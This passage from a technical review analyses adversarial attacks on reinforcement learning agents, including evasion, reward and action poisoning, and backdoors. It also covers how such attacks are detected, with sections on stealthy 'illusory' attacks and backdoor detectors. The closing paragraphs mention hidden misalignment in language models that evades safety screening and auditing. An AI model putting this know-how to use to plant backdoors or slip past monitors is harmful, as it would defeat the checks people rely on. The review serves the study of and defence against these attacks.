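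That network had a similar design and had trained on the same replay memory, which an outsider would rarely have. The 70 per cent also counts any perturbation that had an effect, whether or not it was the intended one. Suppose an attacker uses a copy to make 100 perturbations meant to make the investment agent buy B. If 70 of them stop it buying A, but half of those make it buy C, a denial-of-service attacker has succeeded 70 times and an evasion attacker 35 times. The more actions the agent can choose from, the more ways an evasion attack can fail. An inaccurate copy is therefore more useful for denial of service than for evasion, which is a good reason to accept a weaker version of Nodari's claim.

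The quality of the copy matters for denial of service too. In Atari experiments by Huang and colleagues, attacks did less damage when the attacker's network was trained by a different method from the victim's, although scores still fell significantly in most games. When the attack made large changes to a few pixels, a network trained by a different method worked almost as well as the victim's own in most cases.

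Transfer can also be much more successful in one direction than the other. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) compares several policies for the same simulated robots. For the Hopper robot, 98 per cent of the perturbed states that fooled a policy trained with PPO also fooled one trained with another method, A2C, but only 13 per cent of those that fooled the A2C policy fooled the PPO policy. An attacker who tested a perturbation only on a copy would not know whether to expect the high rate or the low one. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that perturbations fail to transfer because they fit the peculiarities of the copy too closely and because the victim makes its decisions differently.

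*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that an attacker needs the original training environment to train a copy as Huang and colleagues did. It describes an attacker who instead sends observations to the victim, records the victim's actions, and trains the copy to imitate them. This attacker can know less about the environment, but must be able to query the victim and still needs realistic observations to send.

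Behzadan and Munir also used a copy to attack a Pong agent while it was learning. Their attacker knew the reward function, the format of the observations and roughly how often the agent updated part of its network, but not the network itself. The attacker first trained a policy to lose, then trained a copy of the victim on the victim's own experience. At every step, the attacker altered the next frame so that the copy preferred the move the losing policy would make. The victim's score soon fell below that of an unattacked agent, and the victim kept losing. Because the attacker was still altering frames, the victim may have learned to lose or may only have been reacting to the altered frames.

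### Learning an attack from queries

*SEBA* describes an attack that does not need a copy of the victim's policy. The attacker sends perturbed images to the victim and observes its actions and rewards. From these observations, one network learns to estimate how much reward the victim will collect after seeing a given image. A second learns to produce perturbations that lower the estimate, and a third penalises images that look unnatural. The attacker also trains a model of the environment to generate simulated training steps, which reduces the real steps from 800,000 to 160,000.

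The victims controlled simulated robots from camera images, and the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table compares the victims' rewards under SEBA and under the best of five white-box attacks. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the attacker tried to push one component of the victim's action, such as the torque at one joint, into a chosen interval covering a tenth of the possible range.

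| Task | No attack | Best white-box attack | SEBA | Success at steering one component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 29 | 1.6 | 96.6% |
| Walker Walk | 944 | 150 | 36 | 91.3% |
| Walker Run | 718 | 39 | 17 | 95.6% |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 26 | 0.3 | 93.2% |
| Hopper Stand | 850 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 98.8% |

Inside knowledge can still be useful despite these results. An attacker with full access could also use SEBA, so the best possible white-box attack is at least as strong as SEBA. The white-box methods in the comparison were not the best possible. The strongest of them on Atari games was originally designed for short lists of numbers instead of images. It beat SEBA on those games, cutting the average Pong score from 21 to −21, while SEBA cut it to 3.

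To steer the agent, the attacker changed only the perturbing network's objective and needed the same access as before. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that evasion needs more knowledge than serious denial of service. But it covers only one component of one action at a time, and some of those actions might have fallen in the interval anyway. It also does not show that the attacker could cause a chosen result many steps later.

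Training the attack on the robot tasks took 800,000 queries to the victim, but the trained attack required no more. Two other trained attacks used about 4 million queries each. An attacker who can buy the same robot can make these queries on their own copy. A trading firm's private agent is much harder to practise on, and 800,000 strange price readings would probably attract attention.

### Poisoning an unknown learner

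In much of the early work on poisoning, the attacker knew the environment, the learning method or both. In 2021, Rakhsha and colleagues proved that an attacker can poison agents without knowing either. Their attack, U2, targets a long series of agents that learn the same task one after another, such as virtual assistants for different users.

The attacker starts by replacing every reward with 0 or 1, chosen by a coin flip. Every action then looks equally good, and an agent that reliably finds good policies has to try them all before it can rule any out. The attacker observes the true rewards and next states, and works out which environments are consistent with them. For the remaining agents, the attacker leaves the rewards of the target actions unchanged and lowers the others enough to make the target policy best in every environment still plausible.

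Suppose the attacker wants the investment agent to buy B and knows each asset's gain only to within 0.3. A might gain as much as 5.3 and B as little as 2.7. To be sure that B leads by 0.1, the attacker has to lower A's reported gain by 2.7. An attacker who knew the true gains would need to lower it by only 2.1. Longer observation would narrow the difference but use up more agents.

Rakhsha and colleagues count the attacker's cost as the size of every false change plus a penalty λ for every step on which an agent departs from the target policy. The average cost per step is at most roughly

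c · k/L + (Δ + λ + m) · N(T)/T.

Here L is the number of agents, k is the number used for coin flips, c is the cost of a coin-flip step, and Δ is the largest change a fully informed attacker would make. N(T) bounds how often an agent chooses a clearly inferior action in T steps, and m is the extra change the attacker accepts because its knowledge is imperfect (0.6 in the example). The attacker's lack of knowledge therefore adds the first term and m. Because k grows only with the logarithm of L, the first term approaches zero as the number of agents grows, and the second does so as the number of steps grows if the agents are no-regret learners.

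To make up for this ignorance, the attacker must be able to see every state, action and true reward, and to falsify any reward. The proof also assumes that the number of states is limited, that the agents visit all of them under any policy, and that the learners have guarantees that deep neural networks generally lack. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) provides experimental evidence for deep networks. Its attacker knew neither the learning method nor how the environment worked, but got agents to take actions close to the target ones with limited changes to the rewards.

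### Replacing the learner's actions

An attacker who controls the actuators can poison an agent without falsifying any rewards. In *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker lets the agent carry out any action close enough to the target and replaces any other with the worst action available. The agent then attributes the poor result to the action it chose.

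If the target is B, the attacker lets orders for B through and turns orders for A into orders for C. The agent then records a gain of 3 for B and 1 for A and C, and learns to buy B. This method can't teach the agent to buy C, because the attacker has nothing worse than C to substitute for orders for A and B.

The attacker doesn't need to know in advance which action is worst. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a method for finding it by trial when the actions are discrete, and this method performs nearly as well as a fully informed attacker. Luo and colleagues extend this to continuous actions, such as a steering angle, by dividing the range into ever smaller pieces and concentrating on those that seem to earn the least reward. They prove that the share of steps on which the attacker has to intervene falls towards zero if the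 agent learns well enough in a changing environment.

In the test with a simulated slider on a rail, more than 98 per cent of the trained agents' actions were close enough to the target. For a vehicle on a flat surface, the figure was about 99 per cent when the agents learned with TD3, but only 71 to 73 per cent with DDPG. A fully informed attacker achieved 77 to 84 per cent with DDPG, so most of the shortfall came from DDPG rather than from the attacker's lack of knowledge.

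Luo and colleagues also compare what earlier attacks on actions require. One attack, which only lowers the victim's reward, needs knowledge of both the environment and the agent, while the 2021 attack, which teaches a target policy, needs neither. The method in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) can be used for either purpose, and in their comparison it needs knowledge of the agent but not of the environment. The knowledge an attacker needs can therefore depend more on the method than on the objective.

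### Several attacks on one network defender

Attacks are easier to compare when they have the same victim. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* tests several attacks on an agent that defends a network of 32 machines, three of which an intruder already controls. The agent tries to protect a critical server and keep as many machines as possible both connected to it and free of the intruder. Without tampering, the agent saved 21 machines when trained with a variant of deep Q-learning and 20 when trained with A3C.

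All the tampering took place during training, although Behzadan and Munir describe some of it as happening afterwards. In every attack below except the first, the attacker could at each step make one healthy machine look compromised and one compromised machine look healthy.

| Attack | What the attacker knew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sign of 5% of the rewards | The network in training | Slower learning, but the agent still found the best actions |
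| Hide the action the agent currently prefers | The network in training | 3.3 machines saved (deep Q-learning), 4.9 (A3C) |
| The same, with only two candidate machines for each kind of false report | The network in training | Weaker, but fewer than half the usual number saved |
| The same, using substitute agents | Agents the attacker had trained | Only slightly weaker again |
| Hide the action the agent should finally learn | The full sequence of best actions | More damage, especially against deep Q-learning |
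| Promote a particular wrong action | The full sequence of best actions | Less damage than hiding the right one |

The substitute agents worked even when the attacker trained them with a different method from the victim's. But white-box attacks had already identified most of the candidate machines, so these attackers benefited from some inside knowledge. Attacks confined to the first three steps of each episode were weaker but still effective.

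The paper calls the attacks in the last two rows targeted, but it measured success by the damage to the network, not by whether the agent took an action the attacker had chosen. The comparison therefore shows that more knowledge makes denial of service more effective. It is not a fair test of evasion, because an attacker who needed one particular machine left connected might have achieved that with an attack that counts as weak here.

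### The least knowledge that has been enough

The table lists the least demanding attacks covered so far. Someone may still find one that needs less.

| Objective | Knowledge | Access | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service, unpredictable damage | None | Changing what the agent receives | Random noise on robots; Nodari's random removal of labels |
| Denial of service, severe damage | The victim's actions and rewards in practice runs | Practice runs, then control of observations | *SEBA*: at least 96% of the reward lost in five robot tasks |
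| Evasion, one component of an action | The victim's actions and rewards in practice runs | Practice runs, then control of observations | *SEBA*: 91 to 99% success |
| Evasion, a whole behaviour | The victim's actions in practice runs and examples of the behaviour | Practice runs, then control of observations | Yamabe and colleagues: 58% average success in ten robot-arm tasks |
| Poisoning through rewards | A target policy and the agents' states, actions and true rewards | Control of rewards while many agents learn | Rakhsha and colleagues: a proof for no-regret learners |
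| Poisoning through actions | A target policy and the agent's states, actions and rewards | Control of actions during training | Luo and colleagues: a proof, and 71 to over 99% of actions close to the target in two simple tasks |

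## Subtlety and detection

Nodari's claim that evasion is harder to detect than denial of service depends on what makes an attack subtle. Researchers call an attack subtle or stealthy for at least four different reasons:

- The changes are small. A forged market indicator of 0.47 instead of 0.50 looks quite ordinary.
- The interventions are few. The attacker alters one reading in a year and leaves the rest alone.
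- The altered inputs are statistically normal. Over many periods, the victim sees each kind of input about as often as usual and in a plausible order.
- The damage is hard to see. The victim performs about as well as before.

An attack can be subtle in one of these senses and obvious in another. Nodari's attack in Keys World altered almost nothing, hiding a single run of labels, but an agent that had never failed in testing then failed in two episodes out of three. By contrast, Yamabe and colleagues' attack forged every observation, but the return of their speeding robots rose.

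Small changes can also be easy to detect. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, argue that limiting the size of each change does not guarantee stealth, because the limit ignores both the victim's detection method and how one state normally follows another. For example, a car's reported position may be wrong by half a metre without looking odd, but if the error jumps from left to right ten times a second, the reported motion is impossible for a car.

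The attacker can usually choose the size, number and statistical pattern of the changes whatever the objective. McMahan and colleagues model stealth as a set of permitted manipulations and the attacker's aim as a separate payoff. The same set applies whether the attacker wants to lower the victim's reward or make the victim's actions match a target policy. The objective does affect how visible the damage is, because denial of service has to lower performance and evasion does not. Nodari's claim is therefore most plausible when the owner looks for attacks by monitoring performance.

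### How long a loss stays hidden

Suppose the investment agent's gains vary from period to period with a standard deviation of 10 units. The owner knows that a healthy agent gains 5 on average, and investigates if the average since some date is more than two standard errors below that. After n periods the standard error is 10/√n, so a loss of d per period reaches the threshold when

d = 20/√n, or n = 400/d².

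If a denial-of-service attacker makes the agent buy C every time, the loss of 4 units per period reaches the detection threshold after about 25 periods. If an evasion attacker makes it buy B every time, the loss of 2 units per period reaches the threshold after about 100. The test then has an even chance of detecting the attack, and after four times as many periods it is almost certain to. A single diverted purchase of B lowers the return by 2 units, a fifth of the normal variation, and may never be detectable in the returns.

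An attacker who wants the agent to fail can also make it fail slowly, although evasion looks harder to detect in this comparison. If the attacker diverts only one purchase in ten to C, the average loss, d, is 0.4 per period. The test reaches its threshold after 400/d² periods, when the total loss is 400/d, so a slower attack does more damage before the owner notices.

| Attack | Average loss per period | Periods to reach the threshold | Total loss by then |
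|---|---|---|---|
| C every time | 4 | 25 | 100 |
| B every time | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| C one time in ten | 0.4 | 2,500 | 1,000 |

How much an attacker needs, and how soon, can matter more than the attack's objective. A rival who needs the agent to fail this month cannot wait 2,500 periods, and an evasion attacker who needs to sell a large holding of B this month also has to act quickly and accept a higher risk of discovery.

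Even so, a test for losses will never notice an evasion attack that costs the victim nothing, however long it lasts.

### Nodari's Impact Score

To compare the attacks in the thesis, Nodari combines damage and stealth in one number:

Impact Score = 0.5√F / (T + 0.5),

where F is the share of episodes that the victim fails and T is the tampering rate. The score runs from 0 to 1. Two of the attacks on the single unshaped Keys World agent show how it works. Hiding only the first run of a label caused 66.4 per cent of episodes to fail with a tampering rate of 0.19 per cent:

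0.5 × √0.664 / (0.0019 + 0.5) ≈ 0.81.

Hiding the chosen label every time made every episode fail, but with a tampering rate of 63.93 per cent:

0.5 × √1 / (0.6393 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44.

The less destructive attack therefore scores almost twice as high.

The constant 0.5 comes from an assumption, which Nodari describes as arbitrary, that altering 20 per cent of the labels gives a 50 per cent chance of detection. The squared score is F multiplied by (0.5/(T + 0.5))², and the second factor acts as the attacker's chance of escaping detection. That chance is about 51 per cent at a tampering rate of 20 per cent, as intended, and still 11 per cent if the attacker alters every label. Nodari measured how much the attacks tampered but did not measure how often a detector caught them.

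An attacker's risk of being caught depends not only on the tampering rate but also on what the owner checks and how many episodes the attack lasts. Suppose the owner compares one label in a hundred, chosen at random, with the original camera image. An attacker who alters 100 labels in a 500-step episode has a 63 per cent chance of being caught in that episode. An attacker who hides one label per episode has a 1 per cent chance of being caught in each episode, which rises to 63 per cent over 100 episodes. An owner who never compares labels with images will not catch either attacker this way.

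The score also doesn't count the agent's failures as evidence of an attack. Under the attack that scores 0.81, the chance of even five successes in a row is about 0.4 per cent, so an attentive owner would soon know that something was wrong, but not the cause.

The tampering rate is also flawed because it depends on episode length. One hidden label is 1.5 per cent of a 65-step episode but only 0.2 per cent of one that reaches the 500-step limit. An attack that leaves the agent wandering until it reaches that limit can therefore seem stealthier just because the episode is longer.

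### Trading damage for time

Russo and Proutiere replace assumptions of this kind with a measure of how much evidence an attack leaves. Their attacker changes the victim's actions before they reach the environment. The victim observes the states and its own intended actions, and tries to detect the attack as soon as possible without too many false alarms.

They measure the evidence per step by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-state probabilities with and without the attack. Its average over time is the information rate, I. If false alarms come T steps apart on average, and T is large, even the best test needs an average of at least about

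ln(T) / I

steps to detect an attack.

The same calculation works with the investment agent's gains in place of the next state. If the gains follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, a loss of d per period gives an information rate of d²/200, which is 0.08 for a loss of 4 and 0.02 for a loss of 2. With one false alarm per 1,000 periods, the delays are about 86 and 345 periods. These delays are longer than in the simple test because this owner tolerates fewer false alarms and doesn't know when the attack began. Halving the loss still quadruples the delay.

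Russo and Proutiere then look for the most damaging attack within a given information rate, and show that it generally includes some randomness. The slow attack on the investment agent suggests why. If the attacker diverts every tenth purchase to C, an owner who has worked out the pattern knows which periods to examine, and the information rate is 0.008. If the attacker picks one period in ten at random, an owner who sees only the gains cannot tell which periods to examine, and the rate falls to about 0.0009 for the same average loss.

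In a test on a simulated warehouse that orders stock to meet uncertain demand, one attacker could change each order only by a limited amount, while another chose changes at random under a limit on the information rate. The two attacks did similar damage, but the random one took about three times as long to detect. For small systems with known dynamics, an owner can compute the least detectable attack that causes a given loss, and so learn in advance how well any detector could do.

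### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, apply a similar limit to attacks on observations. Their attacker seeks the

minimum E[return], on condition that KL(P₀ ‖ P₁) ≤ ε.

P₀ is the distribution of the victim's observations and actions over an episode without an attack, and P₁ is the same distribution under attack. The divergence is the average, over episodes without an attack, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each episode is under P₀ than under P₁. If the divergence is small, even an ideal observer learns little from each episode about whether an attack is happening. If it is 0, no test based on the victim's observations and actions can do better than guessing.

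Their simplest example has one step and two possible situations, X and Y, which occur with probabilities ⅓ and ⅔. The victim sees which one it is in and picks one of two actions. Without an attack it always picks correctly, and its expected return is 1.

An ordinary attacker always shows the victim the wrong situation, which reduces the return to 0. But the victim then sees X two thirds of the time instead of one third, so the attack is obvious after a hundred episodes.

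An undetectable attacker shows Y whenever the truth is X, and shows X half the time when the truth is Y. The victim then sees X with probability ½ × ⅔ = ⅓, as before, but chooses correctly only when the truth is Y and the attacker shows Y. This happens a third of the time, so the expected return is ⅙. These figures fit a reward of 2 for the right choice in X, ½ for the right choice in Y, and nothing for a wrong choice. The attacker therefore gives up a sixth of the possible damage to remain undetectable.

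In longer tasks, the attacker can keep up the deception by simulating a false world. In one test, the victim controls a cart that has to balance a pole. The attacker first shows a mirror image of the true starting position, so a pole that leans left appears to lean right. From then on, the attacker computes how the imaginary pole would respond to the victim's actions and shows the victim the result. The victim balances the imaginary pole while the real one falls. Some detectors predict the next frame and check whether the policy would act differently on the prediction. They cannot detect this attack, because each false frame follows from the one before.

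Franzmeyer and colleagues compared this perfect attack with two learned attacks, one that keeps the KL divergence low and one by Zhang and colleagues that has no such limit. Their detector had learned what normal episodes look like and added up signs of anything unusual. Its threshold was set to give false alarms in about 3 per cent of normal episodes. The table gives the victim's reward and, after the slash, the share of episodes the detector flagged.

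| System | No attack | Zhang and colleagues' attacker | Low KL divergence | Perfect attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 / 3% | −1,387 / 100% | −980 / 4% | −1,205 / 3% |
| Pole on a cart | 500 / 3% | 9 / 100% | 11 / 4% | 30 / 3% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 / 3% | −1,644 / 100% | −241 / 0% | 6 / 3% |
| Hopper | 958 / 3% | −762 / 96% | −261 / 2% | 679 / 3% |

The two stealthy attacks did less damage than Zhang and colleagues' attacker in every system, but the detector flagged them about as rarely as it flagged normal episodes. Limiting the size of the changes hid an attack much less well, since Zhang and colleagues' attacker still set off the detector in 76 to 100 per cent of episodes with changes a quarter as large.

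The results for the learned low-divergence attack are less general than they look, because Franzmeyer and colleagues tuned its limit to this particular detector's sensitivity in each system. A different detector might do better. The perfect attack does not depend on the detector, but it needs a model of the system's dynamics, complete control of the observations, and symmetrical starting positions. In Hopper it reduced the reward by less than a third.

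People had the same difficulty as the detector. Ten graduate students who did not know the study's purpose watched a normal video of the pendulum and the pole, then judged whether the system in each of 42 clips was the same. They rejected 34 per cent of the normal clips and 32 per cent of those with the low-divergence attack, compared with 81 per cent for Zhang and colleagues' attacker and 83 per cent for a simpler attack. The study was small, and the pole clips were only ten frames long. Because the students rejected a third of the normal clips, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between normal clips and those with the low-divergence attack.

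All these attacks aim at denial of service, so they are a counterexample to the idea that denial of service is easier to detect than evasion. In one respect, perfect stealth is harder to combine with evasion than with denial of service. It requires a divergence of 0 over the victim's actions as well as its observations, so the victim must take each action exactly as often as it would without an attack. The victim in the one-step example does so, but in the wrong situations, which is enough to ruin its return. A perfectly hidden evasion attacker cannot make an agent buy more of B than usual and can at most change when the agent buys it. An agent that always buys A is safe from perfect attacks with either objective.

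This counterexample is limited, however, because illusory attacks falsify only what the victim observes and do not hide the real damage. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim works out its reward from its observations, so false observations also conceal the loss from the victim. But the victim's owner may have other evidence, such as a second camera that shows the pole falling or a bank balance that shows an investment agent losing money.

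### Detecting poisoned data and backdoors

When an attack targets an agent that is already trained, the owner can compare the agent's behaviour before and after the attack began. A poisoned agent may have behaved the same way since training, with no sudden change to notice. The owner can look for poisoning by inspecting the training data, monitoring the agent's performance or testing the finished policy.

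Inspection works best when the false records stand out. Suppose the investment agent trains on 100 records per asset, with gains that again vary by 10. Each asset's average is then uncertain by about 1, so if an attacker lowers every record of A by 1.05, its average moves no more than it might by chance. With 10,000 records, the uncertainty falls to 0.1 and the same shift is easy to detect, but only for an inspector who knows what the true average should be.

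Some backdoors are harder to detect than others. A simple range check would catch the extreme gains in the SleeperNets illustration, but not Q-Incept or Daze. Detecting Q-Incept would require noticing that the recorded actions are false, and Daze does not falsify even those. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a language model misaligned.

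Monitoring performance can reveal a target policy that constantly reduces the agent's gains. The two-standard-error test works as well on an agent that has learned to buy B as on one that an attacker steers to B every time, provided that the owner knows what a clean agent would gain. Backdoors are much harder to detect this way. If a backdoor reduced the investment agent's gains by 3.5 per cent, the largest loss for any agent in the SleeperNets tests, the test would need about 13,000 periods to detect it.

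*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why a backdoor that an attacker writes into a trained network can be hard to detect. The smaller the altered weights are relative to the normal input, the harder it is to detect a change in performance when the trigger is absent. Rewards can also look normal while a backdoor is active, as *BehaviorGuard* points out, so defences that wait for an unusual reward will miss such cases.

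Some tests of the finished policy have the same weakness. *Plan2Cleanse* searches for sequences of an opponent's moves that might activate a backdoor, and counts a sequence as a trigger if it leads to a low return. This suits backdoors meant to make the agent fail. But if a trigger made the investment agent buy an asset that was as good as A but belonged to the attacker, this kind of search would miss it. Evasion is harder to detect in this case because the agent's return doesn't fall.

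*BehaviorGuard* looks at the policy's action probabilities instead. At each step it computes

½ Σ ((pₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²,

where pₖ is the current probability of action k, and μₖ and σₖ are its average and standard deviation in clean runs. Suppose a clean investment agent gives A, B and C average probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, with standard deviations of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. If the probabilities at one step are 0.84, 0.07 and 0.09, the score is ½(9 + 0 + 36) = 22.5, compared with an average of 1.5 in clean runs. The agent would probably still buy A, so the score can give a warning before anything goes wrong.

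The method then combines the average score over a run with the share of scores that would be rare in clean runs, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a level that only 5 per cent of clean runs reach. According to *BehaviorGuard*, learning a backdoor leaves traces in these scores even when no trigger is present. Backdoored agents' scores were more spread out than those of clean agents in the game Breakout, but unusually concentrated in simulated sumo wrestling, where a detector that flagged only erratic behaviour would have missed the backdoor. The method's main difficulty is that it needs a clean policy for comparison, which an owner who has only downloaded a suspect policy may not have.

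*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) takes its baseline from the suspect agent itself. The method runs the agent in an environment trusted to contain no trigger, records what it does in each state, and fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the records. The model's uncertainty is low for cases similar to those recorded and high for unfamiliar ones. In deployment, the method inserts each new state and action into the recorded runs and measures the model's uncertainty. High uncertainty suggests that a trigger has changed the agent's behaviour. The method needs no access to the agent's parameters and can assess a step before the episode ends.

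Across seven games, *PolicyGuard* achieved an average AUROC of 0.856 for triggers added to observations and 0.859 for triggers made up of an opponent's moves. AUROC is the chance that a random triggered step gets a higher score than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On hard-coded backdoors, two older methods that search for the trigger scored near 0.5, while *PolicyGuard* scored 0.868 and 0.878.

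These are good results for a difficult problem, but detectors this accurate would still raise many false alarms if triggers were rare. If the scores of normal and triggered steps follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.856 that wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal steps would catch about a fifth of triggered ones. With 100 triggered steps among 100,000, it would raise about 20 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. A trigger that lasted for many steps would be easier to find, because the owner could wait for several alarms in a row.

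Whether tests detect a hidden behaviour in a language model may also depend on how the attacker planted it. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a summary of recent papers, describes a benchmark of 56 models with hidden behaviours. The ranking of the auditing tools depended heavily on how each model had acquired its behaviour, and the main bottleneck was the investigating agent rather than its tools.
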